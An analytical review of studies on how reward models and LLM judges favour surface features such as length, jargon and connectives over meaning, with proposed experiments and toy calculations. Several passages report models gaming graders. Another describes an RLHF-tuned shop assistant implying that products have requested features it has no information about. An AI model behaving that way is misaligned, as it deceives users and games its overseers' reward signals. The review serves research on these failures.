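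The other two features, lists and sycophancy, gave different results. The reward models preferred lists in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred them at nearly the same rate. People chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. The LLM judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time.

These comparisons don't always hold the meaning constant. In the paper's example of length, the longer answer adds that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and that it lowers cortisol, a hormone associated with stress. A grader might reasonably prefer the longer answer for these extra facts. Vagueness is a better test of whether graders reward the surface of a text over its meaning, because the vague version is broader but tells the reader less. The reward models preferred the vague version about 61% of the time.

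### Whether people's taste is the source

The human results don't fit well with the explanation that people like flashy answers and reward models copy that preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how the difference in a feature between two answers correlated with which answer won. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. They describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences than of people's. The signs matter more than the sizes, because people slightly favored answers with less of a feature while the model favored answers with more.

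The reward models' training data may explain the difference. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, answers with a list beat answers without one 65.5% of the time, and answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues think the reward models exaggerated these modest tendencies.

People can produce such data without liking jargon. Suppose a rater compares two answers about kidney stones, and the one by the better-informed writer uses more medical terms. The rater picks it because it is more accurate, but a reward model may learn to give higher scores to answers with medical terms. Similarly, if good explanations contain many sound uses of connectives such as "because", and raters choose those explanations, a reward model could learn to give higher scores to text that contains these words.

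In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple programs to predict which of two chatbot answers people had voted for in MT-Bench, a widely used collection. The programs used only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting, and were right 67.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers can't tell whether the voters liked these features or whether the better answers just tended to have them.

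People in general may not dislike these features as much as Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters did. The raters for four of the features had to write a detailed justification of each choice, which probably made them read more carefully than a hurried rater would. For vagueness, the raters were three of the researchers, judging answers about their own field. Ismayilzada and colleagues' non-experts, who read short stories, had quite different tastes. People's preferences seem to depend on how closely they read and what they know, so "human taste" may be too general to explain much.

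### Correcting a reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models by training them on new comparisons. In the original training data, they found pairs in which neither answer had a given feature. GPT-4o then rewrote the losing answer to add it, and they trained the reward model to keep preferring the winner. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature. For the structure and jargon features, they also added some ordinary chatbot conversations.

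Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The improvement in miscalibration came almost entirely from two of the five features:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
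| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The last three changes could easily be due to chance. If the increases for sycophancy and structure are real, they occurred because the reward models already rewarded those features no more than people did, and training the models to reward them less moved them away from human preferences.

The corrected models did about as well as before on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues take this as a sign that the correction did no harm, but a reward model could become worse at judging substance and still do fairly well on the test. Chen and colleagues found that a program that uses only surface features can reproduce 62.4% of RewardBench's answers, and that always choosing the shorter answer gets 59.7% right.

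A developer could use the same method on connectives by adding unsupported ones to losing answers. But if "because" appeared more often in those answers, the reward model might learn to penalize the word itself, just as the original correction may have biased the models too far against lists. The winning answers would need about as many connectives, all of them supported, so that the reward model could distinguish the two only by checking what the connectives join.

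### Grading nonsense

In 2015, the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked people to rate how profound they found statements that use impressive words but mean very little, such as "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us." Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness*, gave the same statements to language models. GPT-4's average rating was 3.70 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.56 for people.

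The paper counts any rating below 3 as a judgment that a statement is not profound. But the scale shown to raters labeled 2 "somewhat profound" and 3 "fairly profound", so the human raters were also a little impressed. GPT-4 overrated all the statements, including mundane ones, by about the same amount, so its high ratings may reflect a general tendency to rate high more than a particular tendency to overrate nonsense. Most of the other models overrated the nonsense in particular. Tk-Instruct underrated all the statements, even the motivational ones that people found most profound.

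Asking GPT-4 to reason before answering made no difference, but including a few rated statements in the prompt lowered its ratings of the nonsense to the human level. It could evidently tell the statements apart when given examples of the standard to apply.

Herrera-Berg and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 trained with RLHF and one without, and the RLHF version rated every statement as more profound than the other version did. The comparison covers only one pair of small models from 2023. Since the ratings also rose for mundane statements, RLHF may have made the model more agreeable without making it worse at recognising nonsense.

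Much newer models have a similar problem. In March 2026, The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* reported on tests of OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Heilig began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. Further versions added references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, until the text included phrases like "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Asked to rate the literary quality of each version out of 10, the models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features turned on.

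The Star gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. Literary quality also differs from coherence. The plain version, in which a man looks at a camera, is deliberately dull, and a human reader might prefer some strange imagery. Heilig's other finding is more relevant to connectives. Adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower the models' evaluation of it, even though a phrase about the existential void does not make an argument more sensible.

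Heilig also noticed that the models began to call some of the test phrases a "literary experiment" after an earlier version of the experiment appeared in August 2025. Heilig suspects that someone at OpenAI trained them to recognise these phrases. If so, a high score on a published test of nonsense may be weak evidence of how a model handles nonsense it hasn't seen.

Henry Shevlin, of the University of Cambridge, agrees that the effect can "short circuit" a model's judgment but doubts that people are very different. The behavior of Pennycook's raters and of the people at the photocopier gives his doubt some support. The models' weakness can still do harm, because one model may grade far more text than any person could, with the same weakness each time. Shevlin makes a similar point about processes with little human oversight, such as journals that use language models to review submissions.

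### Noticing a change of meaning

A grader may ignore impressive wording and still be a bad judge of sense. One that gives every text 7 out of 10 has no weakness for jargon at all. Chen and colleagues therefore measure two rates together:

S = edits that keep the meaning and leave the verdict the same / all edits that keep the meaning

R = edits that change the meaning and change the verdict / all edits that change the meaning

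A perfect judge scores 1 on both. The judge that always answers 7 has an S of 1 and an R of 0.

In the study, seven LLM judges decided whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. If a trial supports the sentence "The drug may help adults with mild asthma", an edit could widen the claim to "The drug may help people with asthma" or make it more definite, as in "The drug helps adults with mild asthma". Other edits changed only the formatting, word order or level of formality. Three people checked each edit, and the researchers kept it only if a majority confirmed its effect on the meaning. That left 246 edits that change the meaning and 96 that don't.

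On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319. The judges changed their verdict after fewer than a third of the edits that should have changed it, and some kinds of edit were much easier to miss than others:

| Edit | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier, such as "some" to "most" | 44.5% |
| Remove a condition | 37.9% |
| Add an intensifier, such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
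| Remove a hedge, such as "may" | 21.0% |
| Change only the surface | 5.5% |

The high stability is partly a result of the method. Each judge gave a numerical grade, and the researchers set the cutoff between verdicts so that at least 90% of verdicts survived the surface edits. This makes the judges comparable, but the 0.945 is therefore not evidence that LLM judges are stable in ordinary use. Coherence ratings, for example, change a good deal when the question is reworded. The low R is the more important finding, though the judges did respond to meaning to some extent, since changes of meaning altered the verdict nearly six times as often as surface changes did. A judge may also have noticed an edit and lowered its grade, but not by enough to change the verdict.

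The surface edits also left out length, one of the features that reward models favoured most. Chen and colleagues had planned two kinds of edit that add words, but dropped both because the three people couldn't agree on whether the padded sentences claimed more than the originals. The study therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that graders like longer answers.

The judges were mostly small or fast models, so larger models may well do better. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.561, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, had 0.093. The paper's abstract says that asking for accuracy affects the two kinds of overclaiming in opposite ways, but a later section says the researchers did not measure this.

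Deleting a hedge such as "may" changes what a sentence claims but leaves its subject and most of its wording alone, as does replacing the connective "and" with "because." A judge that misses four out of five deleted hedges could plausibly miss an unjustified "because" too, but Chen and colleagues didn't test connectives.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect of connectives. An experiment could do so by joining the same clauses with a sound connective, an unsupported one or none, then comparing how people and reward models score each version. No published study appears to have done this.

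The obvious version compares "The soup was too salty, so nobody finished it" with "The soup was too salty, but nobody finished it". A grader who prefers the first might only like "so" better than "but". Adding a second pair of clauses solves this:

| Clauses | With "so" | With "but" | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was too salty / nobody finished it | Sound | Unsupported | No connective |
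| The soup was too salty / everybody finished it | Unsupported | Sound | No connective |

Each word is now sound once and unsupported once, and so is each pair of clauses. A grader who always prefers "so", or who likes stories in which people finish their soup, gains nothing on average. With enough sets of sentences like these, a researcher could calculate two differences:

penalty for a false relation = average score with a sound connective − average score with an unsupported one

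reward for sounding connected = average score with an unsupported connective − average score with none

A grader can score sound connectives higher than unsupported ones and still score unsupported ones higher than none. For example, the averages might be 7.0 for sound connectives, 6.5 for unsupported ones and 6.0 for none. A model that couldn't find a good reason would then score higher by giving a bad one than by giving none.

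Removing a connective also leaves two short sentences, which some graders may find choppy. Having graders also rate a version joined with "and" would help test for this. If they like the unsupported "but" no better than "and", they are probably rewarding the longer sentence.

The experiment should also include unrelated clauses joined by a connective, as in "The soup was too salty, so the bowls were green". This fault is closer to the one in the library passage, and it may be harder to notice than a "but" where the reader expects "so". No causal or contrastive connective would make sense between such clauses, so the researcher would compare the "so" version with one that uses "and" and one that has no connective.

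People tend to read a sentence closely when it appears on its own, so each version should appear inside an otherwise identical answer of ordinary length. People would then choose the better of the two answers. If they chose the one with the unsupported connective 55% of the time, 400 independent comparisons would be enough to put the result two standard errors from an even split. Repeated ratings of the same few sentences wouldn't be independent, so the experiment would need many different sentences.

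A reward model would score each version separately, and the researcher would convert the score differences to probabilities with the formula used in preference tuning. If an unsupported "so" raised the score by 0.4, the reward model would predict that people prefer that version about 60% of the time. Comparing this prediction with people's actual choices would show whether the reward model matched their preference or exaggerated it, as seems to have happened with jargon.

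Replacing "so" with "therefore" would be a check like Chen and colleagues' surface edits, since the relation between the clauses stays the same and the score should barely change. If replacing "so" with "therefore" changed a reward model's score as much as replacing it with "but", the model would be reacting to the word rather than the relation.

It would also help to divide the human raters into two groups, one that only chooses the better answer and one that first checks every connective. If both groups preferred the unsupported connective to no connective, the raters either can't see the fault or don't mind it. If only the first group did, the likely cause is inattention, and developers could reduce the problem by changing the raters' instructions.

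## Whether training passes the graders' preferences on

Preference tuning could make unsupported connectives more common even if no developer or rater wanted them. The argument has three premises:

1. Graders give higher scores to text with a certain surface feature, such as a "because" that sounds like reasoning.
2. A model can produce this feature more easily than the substance that usually comes with it.
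3. Training makes high-scoring text more probable.

The conclusion is that the feature will spread faster than the substance. The first premise has good support for some features, such as jargon, but nobody appears to have tested it for connectives. The second is plausible, since "because" is a single token and a good reason requires some knowledge of the subject. Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because graders may also reward good reasons, and training would then make those more likely too.

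### A reward with two parts

Suppose a reward model scores sentences about the library's visitors like this:

reward = 2 × substance + 1 × surface

Substance is 1 if the sentence gives a sound reason, and surface is 1 if it contains "because". Each is otherwise 0. A sentence with neither scores 0, one with "because" but no sound reason scores 1, and one with both scores 3.

Developers usually penalize a model for drifting from its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best compromise between a high reward and a small drift:

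new probability = old probability × e^(reward / β) / Z

Here β is the strength of the drift penalty, and Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1 and invented starting probabilities, training has these effects:

| Situation | Sentence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows a good reason | No reason | 60% | 7.6% |
| | Unsupported "because" | 4% | 1.4% |
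| | Sound "because" | 36% | 91.1% |
| The model knows no good reason | No reason | 96% | 89.8% |
| | Unsupported "because" | 4% | 10.2% |

When a good reason is available to the model, training makes "because" much more common and bad uses of it rarer, since "because" followed by a good reason scores highest. When no good reason is available, an unsupported "because" is the highest-scoring option left, and training more than doubles its share. Halving β, which lets the model move further from its starting point, raises that share to 23.5%.

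With these numbers, training increases the total number of faults only if the model lacks a good reason more than about 30% of the time. So if the argument is right, faults should increase mainly where the model has little to say, as it might when asked why people linger in a particular library.

The increase comes entirely from the surface term. Without that term, the share of unsupported sentences in the second situation would stay at 4%. If the grader instead deducted a point for an unsupported "because", the share would fall to about 1.5%.

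### Whether a grader's bias always carries over

The best evidence that training passes on a taste for particular words comes from Juzek and Ward's *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They looked for words that learning from human feedback may have made more common in Meta's Llama model. They then imitated the rating procedure with human participants, who systematically preferred versions of a text that included certain words.

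This supports the first premise for single words and makes the third more plausible. But a word like "intricate" only describes something, while "because" makes a claim about two clauses, so a rater is more likely to notice when "because" is wrong. Juzek and Ward also point out that raters may expect different words than users do.

A grader's bias doesn't always show up in the trained model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. Lamparth and colleagues used one of these five to train a small Llama model with RLHF, and the confidence the model expressed in its answers did not change.

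That model had already been through post-training, and its average stated confidence started at 0.80 out of 1, so earlier training may already have given it the bias. Stating a confidence level also isn't quite the same as leaving out a hedge. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring how a model will behave from what its reward model scores highly.

### Empty rhetoric after RLHF

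In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLHF on a fault closer to unsupported connectives. They take the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without regard for its truth. They study four kinds, including empty rhetoric, which they define as fluent and superficially persuasive text that "lacks substantive content", such as "This red car combines style, charm, and adventure that captivates everyone."

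Liang and colleagues' main test had 1,200 scenarios in an online shop. In each, the customer sees the prices of three products and asks about a feature, and the assistant has a list of features that may be incomplete. They tested versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF aimed at customer satisfaction, and had another language model, o3-mini, label the answers.

In one scenario, a customer wants a television with an OLED screen. The assistant's list gives no panel type for options A and B, and an LED panel for C. Before RLHF, the model reports this and offers to help look for other televisions. After RLHF, it says that A and B could offer "deeper blacks, more vibrant colors, and a wider viewing angle", and doesn't mention that their panel type is unknown.

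If the shop has no OLED television to sell, the assistant can't please the customer with the substance but can still describe a lovely picture. A model under the two-part reward is in much the same situation when it knows no good reason.

Empty rhetoric and unsupported connectives are different faults. The trained model's answer uses "so" correctly when it adds that C has an LED panel, "so it might not match your OLED requirement". The sentence "The bridge closed, so its paint is blue" has an unsupported connective but no flowery language.

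Empty rhetoric rose after RLHF in all three of the study's tests:

| Test | Reported rise in empty rhetoric |
|---|---|
| Online shop | 39.8% |
| Advice from 100 kinds of assistant | 9.4% |
| Political questions | 6.1% |

The paper doesn't specify whether these are relative changes or percentage points. If 20% of answers contained empty rhetoric at first, a relative rise of 39.8% would take the share to 28%, while a rise of 39.8 points would take it to almost 60%. They are probably percentage points, because Liang and colleagues plot the share of responses in their charts and, in a similar comparison, label the gap between two bars with a plus sign and a percentage.

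The rise may be larger in the shop scenarios because the models had been trained for that kind of conversation. Both the RLHF models and those scenarios come from an earlier study by some of the same researchers.

The labels are also fairly uncertain. When people labelled a sample of the answers, their agreement was only 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model matched the majority label 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the kind of fault, but the majority label is less reliable when individuals agree so little.

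Liang and colleagues call the models before RLHF "base models", but one of these models begins its answer about televisions with "I'm happy to help you with that!" A base model would be unlikely to write so much like an assistant, so the comparison probably measures the effect of extra RLHF on a model that was already a chatbot, not the effect of post-training as a whole.

The training achieved its aim, since more than 80% of answers got the top satisfaction rating afterwards. But the study doesn't show that evaluators liked the empty rhetoric. When Llama 3 8B had no information about whether a product had the requested feature, it implied that the product did 20.9% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. Customers may have liked being told that the product had the feature, and the rhetoric may have been a by-product.

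The study also measured whether the models' claims depended on what they internally treated as true:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between the model's belief in a claim and whether it makes the claim|

The researchers estimated the model's beliefs by asking it direct multiple-choice questions and measuring the probability it gave each answer. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly (or reverse them perfectly, as a consistent liar's would) and 1 if they are unrelated. It rose from 0.379 to 0.665 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF mainly made the model less likely to report the truth, rather than less able to identify it. If the same thing happened with connectives, a trained model could write more bad "because"s while still being able to identify them when asked.

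The prompt, as well as training, affects the rate of empty rhetoric. Asking GPT-4o mini to reason before it answered raised the rate by about 21 points. A comparison of two training stages therefore has to keep the prompt the same.

### Rewards for right answers

The first premise of the argument doesn't apply to verifiable-reward training, because a program checks the final answer and words like "therefore" don't affect the score it gives. But training still rewards bad steps when the final answer is right.

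Training that rewards only the final answer often rewards wrong steps too. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by the model Qwen3-8B, with each step judged separately. In solutions with a correct final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong. In solutions with a wrong final answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct, and training on final answers would have penalized them. A wrong step may still be well connected to the others, since it may contain only an arithmetic slip. But a reward that lets through so many wrong steps is unlikely to catch many irrelevant ones.

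Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, studied how this kind of training affects reasoning traces. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. GPT-4o then translated each trace into formal logic and checked it for false premises, misapplied rules, arithmetic mistakes and formatting errors. They counted a trace as coherent if it had none of these.

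On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85% of its traces were coherent, compared with 0% for the base model. Samineni and colleagues counted a trace as coherent only if its final answer was right, so the base model had to score 0% on these problems regardless of how it reasoned.

The models can be compared fairly on problems that both solved, where the trained model's coherence reached 96% and was consistently higher than the base model's. This is some evidence that training on final answers improves the steps too, and against the suspicion that it rewards only how they sound.

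This evidence is weak, though, because GPT-4o labelled only 57.8% of a human-annotated test set correctly. Half of that set consisted of traces with no errors, so a program that always answered "no errors" would have scored 50%. GPT-4o often missed formatting errors because they disappear in the translation to logic. The error categories also count harmless omissions as errors. For example, GPT-4o's instructions include a correct solution about the price of acorns that is marked as faulty because it gives the price of each acorn without writing out the division.

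According to the paper's abstract, training improves local coherence without necessarily producing correct solutions. The experiment can't show this because it didn't measure the coherence of traces with wrong answers.

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested how one model's reasoning trace affects other models. They removed any statement of the final answer from the trace, gave it to five other models, and checked whether the five reached the same answer and whether it was right. The models had to calculate clinical values from a patient's notes.

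Two models received verifiable-reward training on these questions. The results are shares out of 1:

| Writer of the trace | Readers agree, before | Readers agree, after | Readers are right, before | Readers are right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

In the first row, the DeepSeek model's traces led readers to the same answer much more often after training, but not to the right answer more often. This looks like rhetorical coherence growing without a matching gain in substance. In the second row, agreement and accuracy rose together. With only one model showing each pattern, the study shows that agreement can rise without accuracy, but not how often this happens.

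Even the first row has other explanations. The five readers agreed about 25% of the time without a shared trace, and less often when they shared the DeepSeek model's original traces. Part of the later rise may just mean that the traces had stopped being confusing. Readers can also reach the same wrong answer through sound steps if the trace starts from a misread number in the patient's notes, and its connectives would still be supported.

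Changing the reward can reduce bad steps. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) studies solutions that jump to the right answer without a valid derivation. If the model introduces such a jump with "therefore", the jump is close to an unsupported connective. Training with a reward model that scored the whole solution against problem-specific criteria cut these jumps by 71% compared with rewarding only the answer, and also made the models more accurate. The method may not work as well for ordinary prose, because most essays lack the standard of valid derivation that a maths problem has.

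### Other explanations

Suppose a careful study did find more unsupported connectives after post-training. Graders' preferences would be only one possible cause. Another is the expository register, meaning the style people use when they explain things. The model might also have copied the fault from its example answers, or had it from the start. These explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Prediction |
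|---|---|
| Graders' preferences | Faults increase during preference tuning, mainly where the model has no good reason to give. |
| Expository register | Connectives become more common, but the share that are unsupported stays the same. People who write explanations use about as many. |
| Imitation of example answers | Faults increase before preference tuning begins, and the examples contain similar faults. |
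| Habits of the base model | The base model makes the same faults when it writes the same kind of text. |

The least worrying explanation is register. Chatbots spend much of their time answering questions, and an answer to why bread rises should include a "because". Using such words more often would produce more faults per page even if the model were no worse at reasoning.

But the register of the task can't explain everything. In Reinhart and colleagues' study, post-trained models overused participle clauses even though they were continuing texts from many genres. A model might carry a habit from its explanatory answers into a short story, so register could still contribute indirectly.

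Imitation has some indirect support, because studies of reasoning problems found that it changes a model's choice of words more than rewards for correct answers do. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) also found that most of the effect on persuasion came from imitation. In that experiment, 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation, and the researchers measured how much their opinions changed.

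Three of the five groups read texts from a Llama model at different stages of training. The researchers first trained it on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing to write persuasively. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments, and finally used preference tuning on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments. Readers' average change in opinion was 0.103 for texts from the first stage, 0.178 for the second and 0.185 for the third. The second stage raised the average by 0.30 standard deviations, a modest effect, and the third raised it by only 0.03, which could easily be chance.

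This suggests that preference tuning need not add much once a model has imitated good examples, but the comparison was uneven. The preference pairs came from the same collection of arguments as the examples, so they contained little new information. The learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, was also at least ten times lower in the preference stage than in the imitation stage. The study provides little evidence about connectives, because a text may persuade people by giving good reasons.

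Imitation and graders' preferences are also hard to separate. Developers often use another model's answers as training examples. If that model learned to write empty connectives from its own graders, a new model could learn the same habit by imitating it, and someone who studied only the new model would wrongly conclude that graders' preferences played no part.

The evidence on base-model habits is mixed. Mahapatra found a base model that used "However" at about eight times the human rate. But *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that earlier research could not attribute models' overuse of certain words to their training data or architecture, and that the pattern is consistent with an origin in RLHF. Both findings concern only word frequency.

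More than one explanation may be true. A base model might make a few such errors, training on good examples might remove some of them, and preference tuning might bring them back. Comparing only the base model with the final model would then show no change.

### Removing a bias from a reward model

If graders' preferences are part of the cause, developers could try to correct the reward. Fein and colleagues do this by changing a reward model's internal values. For length, they collected long and short correct answers to the same maths questions and averaged the reward model's internal values over each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, p, that represents length. Before the reward model calculates its score, they remove whatever part of its internal values lies along that direction:

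corrected values = original values − (p · original values) × p

As a toy example, suppose the internal values are two numbers, (3, 4), and the length direction is (1, 0). The corrected values are (0, 4), so the score can no longer depend on the first number.

The method reduced biases about length, hedging and the order of options, with little effect on the reward models' accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a standard test, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction. Developers of several newer reward models had tried to remove the usual preference for long answers, which led those models to score long correct answers too low. The method helped with this problem too.

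The correction did not work for sycophancy. Whenever it made a reward model less inclined to agree with users' mistakes, it also made the model less inclined to agree when users were right, or made it worse in some other way. The two kinds of agreement apparently have too much in common inside the model for one direction to separate them.

A developer could look for a "because" direction in the same way, using pairs of answers with and without the word. Removing that direction would remove the surface term from the two-part reward. Training would then neither encourage nor discourage an unsupported "because".

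Discouraging bad connectives would require a direction that separates sound uses from unsupported ones across all subjects, and nobody appears to have tried to find one. Such a direction may be more like one for sycophancy than one for length, because whether a connective is sound depends on the claims it joins. For example, "because the pitch had frozen" is a good reason to cancel a match but a bad reason to cancel a concert.

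### Learning from editors' changes

Another approach is to get better preference data. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on 1,000 paragraphs written by language models and edited by expert writers, teaching the models to prefer the edited versions. The two versions of a paragraph share most of their content, so they have fewer irrelevant differences that could mislead a reward model than two separate answers would. For example, if an editor removes a pointless "because", the pair records that change.

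Chakrabarty and colleagues tested their reward models on 4,729 judgments of writing quality, most of them by experts. The best averaged 74.3% accuracy across the five sets of judgments. A general-purpose reward model that scores 93% on RewardBench got 60.5%, and GPT-4o got 40.9%, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4o did especially badly at choosing between human and AI writing because it usually preferred the AI's.

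Some of the reward model's 74.3% accuracy may come from recognising AI text. It was right 99.8% of the time on one set of comparisons between human and AI writing, but a commercial AI detector, which doesn't measure quality, scored 100% on the same set. The reward model's accuracy was 67.3% when both passages were by people, and 51.0%, about chance, on votes by ordinary users of a chatbot comparison site. So if a developer trained a chatbot to please these experts, ordinary users might not notice the improvement, or might not want it.

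The researchers also tested the reward model on new writing. A language model produced 20 revisions of each of 100 drafts, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. Nine professional writers then ranked the chosen revision, a random revision and the original draft, which received average ranks of 1.58, 2.09 and 2.26 respectively, where 1 is best. Overall, the writers' preferences matched the reward model's 66% of the time.

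This result is promising for prose in general, but the study doesn't report how many of the edits repaired a connective. They dealt with clichés, ornate language and unnecessary explanation, among other faults. The study also used the reward model only to choose among revisions. Training a writing model to maximize the reward model's score would be much more likely to exploit any weakness in it, such as giving high scores to text that merely sounds human.

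### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth and colleagues show what can happen under that pressure. They trained a small Llama model with RLHF and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward:

new reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens from an answer is worth about 2.7 points. These are the averages over four training runs at each setting:

| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strong penalty (λ = 8) |
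|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

A penalty meant to shorten answers did so, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They attribute it to links between features such as length and confidence, so that suppressing one pushes the model towards another that still scores well. For instance, removing hedges shortens an answer, and reward models tend to give hedges lower scores anyway.

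The fall in accuracy may have a simpler cause, since a model that writes less has less room to work out an answer. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The experiment also used only one small model and one reward model. Whatever the cause, a developer who checked only answer length would have judged the correction successful and missed the fall in accuracy.

The paper also proves that developers can't rule out this problem by testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of texts, even if they know the true quality of every text. The proof keeps the reward model and the texts the same and changes only the model to be trained. Depending on that model, the same correction can succeed, overshoot or shift the bias elsewhere, while every test score stays the same. Developers therefore have to train a model with the corrected reward and examine what it writes, including features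 they weren't trying to change. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to show that its method had succeeded by this standard.

Connectives are easy to replace. If a developer penalized unsupported uses of "because" and "therefore", a model could avoid the penalty by using a participle instead. "Visitors stay longer than they used to, reflecting the building's age" makes almost the same bad claim as the original sentence, but a program that searches for a list of connectives would score it as an improvement.
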